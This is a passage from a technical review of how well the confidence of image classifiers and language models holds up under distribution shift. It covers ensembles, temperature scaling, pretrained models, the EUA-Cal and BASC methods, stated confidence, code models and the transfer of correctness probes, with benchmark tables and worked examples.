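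$$(\bar p-Y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-Y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

The last term measures how much the networks' predictions differ. The squared error of the averaged prediction is therefore never higher than the networks' average squared error, and averaging helps most on inputs where their predictions differ most. Training on the same labels makes networks with different random starting weights give similar predictions on the training data, but their predictions can still differ on a badly blurred picture. Averaging then lowers confidence on the inputs where high confidence is least justified.

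If the networks all give "cat" 0.95, the last term is zero and the ensemble is exactly as wrong as each member. Suppose every boat in the training photographs is on water, and ten networks all learn to label photographs of water "boat". All ten will confidently mislabel a photograph of an empty lake, and their average will be just as confident. Concept shift has the same effect. Ten models trained on records from before the shop changed its discount button would all predict that the button is safe.

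A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the members have the same mean squared error e², and let ρe² be the average product of two members' errors, so that ρ is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The mean squared error of the ensemble is then

$$e^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

Five members achieve 80% of the possible reduction and ten achieve 90%, for any ρ. This fits the finding that five networks are nearly enough. But adding members cannot remove the shared part, ρe².

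The median Brier scores that Ovadia and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of ρ. On CIFAR-10 the score fell from 0.425 for one network to 0.299 for ten, which implies a ρ of about 0.67. On ImageNet it fell from 0.733 to 0.667, which implies about 0.90. The medians may come from different distortions, and some of the shared error is unavoidable because the damage has destroyed the evidence. Still, networks that differ only in their random starting weights seem to make largely the same errors on damaged ImageNet pictures. The ensemble was well calibrated there despite this, because failing to recognize the same pictures doesn't harm calibration if confidence is also low.

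### Newer network designs

The networks in the 2019 benchmark now look old, and so do some of its conclusions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared network designs instead of add-on methods, using 180 models from 16 families. Most earlier image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Two of the newer families work differently. The Vision Transformer uses a design originally made for language, and MLP-Mixer is built from plain layers of fully connected units.

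On distorted ImageNet images, calibration worsened more slowly in these two families than in the others, both before and after temperature scaling. Larger models within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images, as Guo and colleagues had found, but in most families they were better calibrated than smaller ones under strong distortion. For the best families, ECE rose much less than the error rate. Minderer and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice for such models than the loss of calibration.

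They also tested three image collections without artificial distortion: a new ImageNet test set; 30,000 drawings, sculptures and other renditions; and 7,500 photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them. The models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet also had the best combination on all three. Ovadia and colleagues found that source calibration was a poor guide to calibration under shift, but they compared correction methods applied to one network rather than different network designs. The best correction method on clean data may not be the best on damaged data, whereas a network design that does well on clean data tends to do well on damaged data too.

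Three of the researchers, Minderer, Zhai and Houlsby, had also helped develop the Vision Transformer, so the team was partly assessing its own design. The team released its measurements for others to check. The number of pretraining images had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, one convolutional model had an ECE of 0.0185 on clean ImageNet whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Model size didn't explain the gap between model families either. That leaves architecture as the likely explanation, but the researchers describe any role for its built-in spatial assumptions as speculation.

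A model that is underconfident on clean pictures can become better calibrated as the pictures get worse. This happened with one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. Its developers had used label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct label, say, 95% of the probability rather than all of it, and this left the network underconfident on clean pictures. As damage lowered its accuracy, the accuracy moved closer to its confidence. Similarly, a model that is always 70% confident has an ECE of 0.20 if it gets 90% of clean pictures right, and zero if it gets 70% of damaged ones right, even though its confidence doesn't respond to the damage.

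When Minderer and colleagues removed this head start by temperature scaling the models on clean data, those trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength of distortion. A low ECE at one strength of shift is therefore weak evidence that a method is robust, and the method has to be tested at several strengths as well as on unshifted data.

Better calibration may also matter less than better accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared a large convolutional model with a smaller one whose ECE was 0.009 lower but whose error rate was 0.08 higher. They assumed that a user could reject uncertain predictions for a fixed penalty, as a doctor might send a scan to a colleague. The more accurate model had the lower overall penalty unless the user rejected more than about 70% of cases. This result depends on the penalties chosen and on a calibration gap far smaller than those in the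 2019 table.

### Hospitals, scanners and regions

Researchers can set the strength of blur and noise, but a new hospital scanner can change more than the sharpness of its images. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur outside the laboratory. They trained chest X-ray classifiers on one collection and tested them on another. Breast-density classifiers went from one scanner to several others, tissue classifiers from three hospitals to two new ones, and eye-disease classifiers from American pictures to French and Indian ones, some taken with mobile phone cameras. The remaining tasks involved wildlife pictures from new places, unfamiliar subgroups of familiar classes, and a change from photographs to sketches and clip art. The researchers proposed no method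 of their own, so they had no stake in which one did best.

Ensembles held up under distribution shift. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of only three models, chosen at random from the pool they had trained, and these were better calibrated than their members on both source and target data. Earlier studies had disagreed on whether ensembles improve calibration. The pool contained several network designs, so the members probably shared fewer errors than ten copies of one design would. The result may therefore overstate the benefit of the kind of ensemble that Ovadia and colleagues used.

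More specialized methods did not hold up as well. Energy-based calibration, which picks a separate temperature for each picture, had been the best method on distorted CIFAR and ImageNet pictures. It also uses a small set of pictures unrelated to the task. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave plain temperature scaling the same pictures, it did at least as well. Once they controlled for the extra pictures, they found no significant difference between the correction methods. Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature according to how far a picture lies from familiar ones. It helped a lot on the breast scans, did little on several tasks and made some results worse on the tissue slides.

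To calibrate with unrelated pictures, the developer adds photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as there are calibration cases, and labels each one as equally likely to belong to every class. Temperature scaling then fits one number, T, to both sets. The fit penalizes confident answers on the textures, so T goes up for every input. If T rises from 1.5 to 2, for example, a raw yes-or-no confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 instead of 0.88.

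For a single model, this gave the best calibration under shift across the eight tasks. It worked even for medical scans, which look nothing like photographs of textures. But it often made calibration worse on the source, sometimes by a large margin. Minderer and colleagues' warning explains why. A higher temperature makes the model less confident about everything, without helping it recognize unfamiliar inputs. This helps if accuracy is about to fall, but it would do harm on a target that turned out to be easier than the source.

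The same reasoning explains why the unrelated pictures often made ensembles' calibration worse, a result that surprised Roschewitz and colleagues. An ensemble already has lower confidence than its members, because the highest probability in an average can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. It is usually more accurate as well, so an ensemble of calibrated members tends to be underconfident on the source. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 0.80, and together they are right 85% of the time with an average confidence of 0.76. If a shift lowers the ensemble's accuracy to 76% and leaves its confidence unchanged, its calibration gap closes. Using textures to lower its confidence further can then make it underconfident again.

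The order of temperature scaling and averaging has a similar effect. Roschewitz and colleagues got better calibration under shift when they scaled each ensemble member before averaging, but often got better calibration on the source data when they averaged first. Fitting the temperature after averaging removes underconfidence that would otherwise offset overconfidence under shift. Scaling the members first is therefore the better choice when shift is expected, assuming the new cases will be harder.

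The other consistent gain came from pretraining. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned large general-purpose image models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, and found them substantially better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. After a further test, they attributed the gain to pretraining rather than model size. Minderer and colleagues' finding on pretraining does not necessarily conflict with this, because they varied the amount of pretraining in convolutional models and measured the effect on clean ImageNet. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned models that had each been temperature-scaled.

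The choice of training method mattered less. Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with a penalty on very confident predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them it halved the ECE of standard training. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than the standard one.

### Keeping the doubt of an early model

Training itself can worsen calibration. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) bases its method on the finding that ECE often reaches its lowest point early in training and then rises, while accuracy improves only a little. Fine-tuning the language model Llama3-8B on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, raised its accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4% but also raised its ECE from 0.028 to 0.063.

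Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the model at an early stage and trains with a loss that has three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{early}}+\beta\,L_{\text{prototype}}.$$

L_CE is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. L_early grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the saved copy. L_prototype grows as the model's probabilities move away from a second set, calculated from how close each example is to the typical example of each class in the saved copy's internal features. The weights α and β are between 0.1 and 0.3. For the language models, the saved copy was the model either before fine-tuning or after 5 to 15 steps of it.

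On clean CIFAR-10 images, EUA-Cal lowered the ECE of a standard network from 0.034 to 0.005. On distorted images, it had a lower ECE than most rival methods at every distortion strength. The language-model test is more relevant to people who use agents. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other datasets: the harder ARC-Challenge, SciQ, and CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday situations. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter of its answer. The table compares these results with those of models trained on questions from the same dataset as the test.

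| Training questions | Test questions | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, best rival | ECE, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 0.172 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.093 |
| SciQ | SciQ | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| ARC-Easy | SciQ | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | 0.254 | 0.161 | 0.125 |

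The ordinary model's ECE nearly triples from ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge, mostly because the questions are harder. A model trained on ARC-Challenge itself still has an ECE of 0.172, so training on a different set adds only about 0.01. The corrected models lose more from training on a different set, which again shows that good calibration on the source data is partly specific to that data. EUA-Cal removes 79% of the ordinary model's ECE on ARC-Challenge when trained there, but only 49% when trained on ARC-Easy. On SciQ, the shift makes almost no difference to EUA-Cal.

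Xie and colleagues were testing their own method and left out ensembles, dropout and temperature scaling, so we can't tell from the results whether EUA-Cal beats the methods that did best in the earlier benchmarks. EUA-Cal was also less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge after the move (77.6% versus 79.8%).

The gain in discrimination was also much smaller than the gain in calibration. Xie and colleagues measured how well confidence separated familiar pictures from pictures of unfamiliar classes, and the AUROC rose by only 1.3 percentage points on average. (This AUROC compares familiar with unfamiliar inputs, not successes with failures.)

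### The methods compared

The ratings below rest mainly on image classifiers. "Cost" means the cost beyond training and running one ordinary network.

| Method | Source calibration | Calibration under shift | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Good | Better than no correction on photographs, but fades as shift grows; harmful on the advertising data | Almost none | Strong; several independent benchmarks |
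| Temperature scaling with unrelated pictures | Often worse than plain temperature scaling | Best for single models; often harmful for ensembles | A small set of extra pictures | Moderate; eight natural shifts in one neutral study |
| Dropout at prediction time | Good | Good ECE, but a worse Brier score than the unmodified network on ImageNet | Several passes per prediction | Moderate; mainly Ovadia and colleagues |
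| Variational inference | Good on small image tasks | Best on MNIST, middling on CIFAR-10, failed on the advertising data | Twice the storage, several passes and difficult training | Weak beyond small images |
| Last-layer dropout or variational inference | Mixed | Often no better than the unmodified network | Small | Moderate; one benchmark with several kinds of data |
| Ensemble | Good, sometimes underconfident | Best on strongly distorted photographs, and good on natural shifts; middling ECE on the advertising data | Training, storage and running time multiplied by the number of members; three to five are often enough | Strong for images; thinner for text |
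| Newer or pretrained image model | Good | Good, and better still in an ensemble | Access to a large pretrained model | Fairly strong; Minderer and colleagues and Roschewitz and colleagues |
| EUA-Cal | Very good | Better than most tested rivals, but weaker than on the source | An extra early stage of training; nothing extra at prediction time | Preliminary; only its developers' tests, without ensembles or temperature scaling |

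## Language models' token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence in new domains

Most of the classifiers in those benchmarks chose from a short, fixed list of labels. A language model that writes free text has no such list, so its users have to estimate its confidence from its token probabilities, the agreement among its repeated answers, or a number it writes out. The first tests of language models under shift avoided this problem by using them as classifiers.

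### Token probabilities before and after post-training

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and which of four continuations best fits a described situation. Desai and Durrett then tested them on other collections of the same kinds of problem. Confidence was the probability of the chosen label. These are the results for RoBERTa:

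| Task | Accuracy, source | Accuracy, target | ECE, source | ECE, target | Best temperature, source | Best temperature, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, moved to other genres of text | 91% | 79% | 0.019 | 0.036 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Paraphrase, moved from Quora to Twitter | 91% | 87% | 0.023 | 0.096 | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| Continuations, moved to the adversarial set HellaSWAG | 82% | 42% | 0.018 | 0.119 | 1.10 | 2.77 |

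A new domain often brings harder questions, and either the change of domain or the added difficulty can raise ECE. In the continuation task, accuracy fell by 41 points but ECE rose by only 0.10. ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so RoBERTa's average confidence must have fallen by at least 27 points on the harder questions, though not by enough to keep ECE from rising.

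Difficulty explains the paraphrase result less easily. If RoBERTa had become 4 points less accurate at every level of confidence, ECE could have risen by about 0.04 at most, but it rose by 0.07. One possible reason is that the Twitter collection counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link, while the Quora questions were labeled by a different rule. That would make part of the shift a concept shift.

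Temperature scaling fitted on source data worked for the inference task, where it lowered the target ECE to 0.015. ECE was still 0.079 on Twitter and 0.112 on HellaSWAG, where the best temperature was at least twice the one fitted on the source. Label smoothing cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG to 0.021 but raised it on the source to 0.088, because it made the model underconfident there, which helped offset overconfidence under shift. Minderer and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers.

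Developers of current chatbots train a pretrained "base" model further, a stage called post-training, so that it follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the best-known early evidence that this can damage calibration. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but its calibration got worse after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, an entry in an online catalog of calibration results, notes that OpenAI made this measurement itself.

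The same token probability can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice material for the American medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

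### What counts as a new domain

Desai and Durrett knew which questions they had used for fine-tuning, so they could say that tweets were new. It is hard to tell what is new to a current model, because the training data are vast and developers usually don't disclose them. A subject may be missing from the pretraining text, from the post-training tasks, or only from the examples used to adjust the model's confidence, and an outside user can usually check only those examples. Studies that call all of these cases "out of domain" may be measuring different problems.

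Calibration can also vary within a broad domain. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is calibrated on average but overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals. A user who asked only about citations would get overconfident answers, even though every question was still within the domain of "factual questions".

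### Agreement among repeated answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked when agreement among a model's repeated answers should be calibrated without any adjustment. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They counted the model as correct if that group's answer was right.

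Their explanation starts from pretraining, which penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that, on some set of questions, 70% of a model's samples agree on an answer that is right only 60% of the time. Leaving aside the choice of wording and of which wrong answer to give, the average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696.$$

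If the model gave that answer 60% of the time instead, the penalty would fall to 0.673. Pretraining should make this improvement if it is easy to learn, and a model with no such improvements left is calibrated.

But to make the correction, the model needs an internal estimate, before it writes its first word, of how often it will arrive at each answer. It could plausibly have one when asked for the capital of France, but this is much less likely for a long math problem, where the answer depends on steps it hasn't yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would improve it. Their claim that pretraining finds the easy corrections is still a conjecture with partial theoretical support.

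They tested it in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Among three related Mistral models, the base version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

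Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on math. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often had only a small lead over the others. A model whose most common answer appears in 60% of samples and is right 98% of the time has a large calibration error, even though its majority answer is reliable.

This theory gives little reason to expect good calibration on a truly new subject. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that each test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. A tool released after pretraining contributed nothing to the penalty, so pretraining applied no pressure to correct the model's confidence about it.

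Difficulty alone seems to harm calibration less. Among base models that gave short answers, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. For overconfident models, harder questions raise the maximum calibration error, because a model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate. Apart from that limit, accuracy again had little relation to calibration error.

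Choosing hard questions for a benchmark can also make a model look more overconfident. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 200 wrong. If it repeats its answers on a benchmark made of those 200 questions, its accuracy will be zero and its ECE 0.8, although neither the model nor the subject has changed. A high ECE on questions selected for difficulty is therefore a poor estimate of how overconfident the same model will be in an ordinary new subject. SimpleQA, one of the factual sets Nakkiran and colleagues used, consists of questions selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The base models were well calibrated on it, perhaps partly because its developers had selected the questions against other models.

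Agreement between sampled answers also does well as a ranking signal. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, school math and programming problems. Two methods that score how similar the sampled answers are had the best overall results, but how well each method worked depended on the type of task and whether the models reasoned before answering.

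### Moving a calibration curve to other questions

Drawing 50 or 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) introduces BASC, a method that uses as few as two answers per question during calibration and one afterwards. Nobody has to mark any answer right or wrong.

The model answers each calibration question twice, independently, and the method records a 1 if the two answers agree and a 0 if they don't. A single record is almost useless for judging that question, but the average over many questions with similar scores estimates how often answers with that score agree with another attempt.

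Isotonic regression then fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. For example, if three equally large groups with rising scores have agreement rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, it averages the last two rates, giving 0.5, 0.65 and 0.65.

BASC's two main variants differ in the score they put into the curve:

- BASC-TP uses the average token probability of the whole response, including the reasoning (the average is geometric, so long responses aren't penalized for their length).
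- BASC-L first trains a logistic regression to predict agreement from the model's activations at the last token, then fits the curve on separate questions. It is a kind of probe, but it learns from agreement instead of correctness.

Zollo and colleagues prove that the average gap between confidence and the true rate of agreement shrinks toward zero as the number n of questions used for the curve grows, at a rate of at worst

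$$n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}.$$

With 400 questions, this expression is still about 0.9 before it is multiplied by an unspecified constant, so the guarantee has little practical use at that size. The guarantee also applies to agreement rather than correctness, and it no longer holds when the new questions come from a different distribution.

The researchers tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They moved the curves between groups of languages within PolyMath, a multilingual math set, and between PolyMath and GSM8K, a set of school math problems in English. For six of the models, they also moved the curves among three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. The table gives the average ECE for each kind of move and for curves fitted and tested on the same dataset.

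| Signal | Math, same set | Math, other set | Q&A, same set | Q&A, other set | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.175 |
| BASC-TP | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| BASC-L, two answers per question | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

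Raw token probability, stated confidence and direct agreement have no fitted curve, so their figures hardly change between the "same set" and "other set" columns. This is an unusually clean test of domain shift because the test questions come from the same datasets in both columns and are no harder. Almost all of BASC's extra error therefore comes from fitting it on a different dataset.

Under language shift, both variants had an ECE of about 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probability. In the math transfer, BASC-TP's ECE tripled and ended up higher than that of the raw token probabilities it was supposed to correct. BASC-L's ECE doubled, which left it only slightly lower than that of the raw probabilities. On the shifted question-answering sets, both variants still had a much lower ECE than the raw probabilities.

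Zollo and colleagues suggest that BASC-TP fails because the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. For example, an average token probability of 0.9 might correspond to 95% agreement on GSM8K and 75% on PolyMath, so a curve fitted on one would be 20 points off on the other. Most tokens in a long chain of reasoning have little to do with the final answer, so the average also depends on how the model writes. The activations may carry more direct information about the question, which would explain why BASC-L transferred better. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

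An outdated calibration curve does limited harm to discrimination. Because the curve never falls, it can't reverse the order of two scores, though it can make them equal. On familiar data, BASC-TP's AUROC was 0.647, compared with 0.655 for the token probabilities it uses. BASC-L reached 0.685 with two answers per question, and agreement among 100 samples reached 0.836.

Even with 100 samples, the ECE on the question-answering sets was still 0.14. Agreement is only a proxy for correctness, and repeated samples can share a mistake, as members of an ensemble can. For example, after a software update moves a command, a model may name the old menu in all 100 samples.

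### Stated confidence

The stated-confidence figures in that table come from a fairly generous test. Zollo and colleagues tried ten prompts written by other language models and used the best one. The model saw the question and its answer, gave a brief explanation and then wrote a probability. The wording of the prompt made little difference: ECE ranged from 0.195 to 0.227 across the ten.

ECE rose from math to question answering mostly because the questions were harder. Average accuracy was about 84% on the math sets and 50% on the question-answering sets. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, average stated confidence fell only from about 0.98 to 0.90. Zollo and colleagues also found that as accuracy fell, ECE rose substantially for stated confidence and raw token probability but stayed comparatively stable for BASC.

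*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that stated confidence was similarly flat in three smaller models. Each model was asked how confident it was that it could answer a question correctly, without having to answer it. The questions covered competition math, trivia, common misconceptions and a broad range of academic subjects. Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence stayed between 45% and 52% across the four sets, and the other two models' averages varied by at most 11 percentage points.

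The evidence that average confidence stays flat across datasets is stronger than the evidence for its level. Elsewhere in the same paper, Llama's average is 19% to 24% on three of those datasets, with no explanation for the difference. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen averaged about 88%, which fits the general finding that post-training raises stated confidence.

Asking a model for its answer and its confidence together may worsen calibration. Miao and Ungar looked in one model's activations for a direction that separates high from low stated confidence, and another that separates high from low accuracy. The two directions were at best weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence (cosine similarity up to 0.26), but became opposed when it also solved the problem (as low as −0.63). Asking for confidence separately is therefore sensible, but Zollo and colleagues' result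 shows that it isn't enough.

### Code in common and rare programming languages

Writing code in a rare programming language is probably the closest task in this literature to using unfamiliar software. The model has to follow exact rules that it has seen less often, and a test can check whether the result works.

Average token probability has a particular weakness as a measure of confidence in code, because one wrong token can break a program. If a program has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the geometric average is 0.990. If one token's probability drops to 0.5, the average falls only to 0.987, although that token may determine whether the program runs. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) found that the raw confidence of three code models was mostly poorly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.15 when they completed single lines.

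*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tested three signals designed for programs. The first measures the model's uncertainty among its most likely next tokens, the second compares the code with an outline of the algorithm in near-plain language, and the third checks whether programs behave consistently when run. Combined, they averaged an AUROC of 0.776 across five models, compared with 0.696 for the best method borrowed from ordinary text. This is a real gain, but the signals are still only modestly good at ranking correct programs above incorrect ones. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (October 2026) concludes that models' own uncertainty does not reliably identify the programs that fail when run.

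*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, including rare ones, and had them state their confidence in each answer. (The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overrate their performance.) Overconfidence, meaning average confidence minus accuracy, was higher in languages where the models did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, the models tended to be better calibrated or even underconfident.

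Overestimation is plausibly larger where performance is worse, but the reported correlations are hard to use. Several relate accuracy to the difference between two measures of confidence, instead of to confidence minus accuracy. One table gives identical values, including the p-values, for a comparison of languages and a comparison of models. The accompanying text also contradicts the main claim by describing the overestimation as larger where performance was better. The researchers found a weaker pattern when models wrote programs in eight languages, but that analysis has the same problem.

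Another, simpler explanation than unfamiliarity is that the model's stated confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Suppose a model states 85% confidence for every language, and gets 90% of Python questions and 60% of COBOL questions right. It is underconfident by 5 points in Python and overconfident by 25 in COBOL. The same would happen with easy and hard questions about Python alone if the model stated 85% for both.

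Less common programming languages aren't always harder for models. *MultiPL-E* (2022), which translated Python programming problems into 18 other languages, found that models did remarkably well in some less common ones, such as Lua. Comparing a model's confidence in common and rare languages where it is equally accurate would show whether unfamiliarity alone makes that confidence less reliable.

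## Probes and confidence training tested away from their training data

Developers who have a few hundred marked answers can use them to fit a probe to a model's activations, or to train the model further until its stated confidence matches its success rate. Both methods learn from outcomes on particular questions, and both usually do well when researchers test them on more questions of the same kind.

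### How a probe learns the wrong direction

Researchers mark a model's answers right or wrong, then train a probe to predict those marks from the activations the model computed while writing each answer. The default probe in *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is linear. It rescales each activation to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training answers, then fits a logistic regression, σ(w·f̃ + b), where f̃ is the vector of rescaled activations. Zhang and colleagues' calibrator uses a similar regression. The probe gives higher confidence to answers whose rescaled activations lie further along the direction defined by the weights w.

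A new dataset may shift every answer's activations by the same vector d. Every log-odds then changes by w·d, where w is the probe's weight vector. If the change is 2, a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.88 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.985. The probabilities may now be badly wrong, but the answers are still ranked in the same order, and a small number of labeled answers from the new dataset would be enough to estimate the offset.

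A worse failure occurs when the probe's direction no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, a probe might use feature A, which is high when the model recognizes the name in a question, and feature B, which is high when the answer is short. On a trivia dataset, right answers average 1 on both features and wrong answers average −1 on both. Both features are equally predictive there, so the probe adds them with equal weight. In a set of medical questions, right answers tend to be long, so they average 1 on A and −2 on B, while wrong answers average −1 and 2. The probe's average score is now −1 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, so it tends to rank them backwards, although A alone would still have worked. Training on more trivia questions wouldn't have prevented this, but adding some questions from a third dataset might have.

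Evidence that varied training data helps predates most of the current work on probes. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a separate calibrator to predict when a question-answering model would be wrong. The calibrator worked better when its training data included some questions from outside the model's training domain, even when the test questions came from yet another domain. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions partly generalized to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there.

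### Five degrees of shift

Later papers disagreed about whether probes transfer. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, reviewed them and found that no two had used the same combination of test sets. They built a benchmark called ProbeDrift and trained more than 2,000 probes with it. Three of its test sets have answers of about two words, and the other three have answers that average 21 to 54 words. Every probe in the main comparison had 1,800 training examples, from one of five sources:

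- the same dataset as the test questions
- nine other datasets, covering both the same task and a different one
- one other dataset with the same task
- several datasets with a different task
- one dataset with a different task

The benchmark's metric is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To calculate it, researchers discard answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and track the average correctness of the answers that remain. They then compare the area A under this curve with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

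$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{signal}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

If four answers, ordered from least to most confident, are wrong, right, wrong and right, the share of right answers starts at 1/2. Discarding the least confident answer each time changes it to 2/3, 1/2 and then 1, so the average is 0.667. A perfect order would average 0.792 and a random one 0.5, so PRR is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57. The AUROC would be 0.75. A PRR of 0 is chance, and a negative PRR is worse than chance. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures discrimination, not calibration.

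Stacey and colleagues mostly measured correctness with AlignScore, a small language model's estimate of how well an answer agrees with the reference answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on short answers:

| Signal | Same dataset | Test dataset held out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
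| Last-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention probe (Uhead, one layer) | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Distance-based hybrid (HUQ-SATMD) | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sequence probability, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe outperforms sequence probability on the dataset it was trained on but does worse on all others. Probes do worse on Gemma-2-9B, where the middle-layer probe drops from 0.58 on its training dataset to between 0.11 and 0.35 on others, while sequence probability scores 0.64. Of the existing trained methods, only the distance-based hybrid outperforms sequence probability under any shift, by 0.02 on one of the two models.

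These figures may slightly overstate the middle-layer probe's performance, because they come from one random starting point. When Stacey and colleagues repeated part of the test with five starting points, the average was 0.31 instead of 0.36 with the test dataset held out, and 0.22 instead of 0.30 after training on a different task.

The middle-layer probe's performance did not fall steadily across the five degrees of shift. It did worst after training on a single dataset with the same task, which for the short-answer tests was MedQUAD, a set of medical questions. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, it scored 0.03 after training on MedQUAD but 0.33 after training on three collections of summaries. A shared task therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their shifts mix changes in task, subject, answer length and difficulty.

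The activations on the new datasets still contained information about correctness, since a linear probe trained and tested on any one of the datasets could find it. The likely problem is that the relation between activations and correctness differs between datasets. Stacey and colleagues also fitted a heavily simplified linear model, which reduces the activations to two dimensions. On TriviaQA, its predictions had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.54 when the model was trained on TriviaQA and 0.26 when it was trained on the other datasets. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.07.

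### Longer answers, and who marks them

With longer answers, the probes failed even under the mildest shift. The middle-layer probe for Llama scored 0.32 on its own dataset, 0.03 with the test dataset held out, and between 0.04 and 0.12 under the other shifts. Sequence probability also failed, scoring −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma. A probe that another team had designed for long answers scored −0.02, even with its training set expanded to 10,000 examples.

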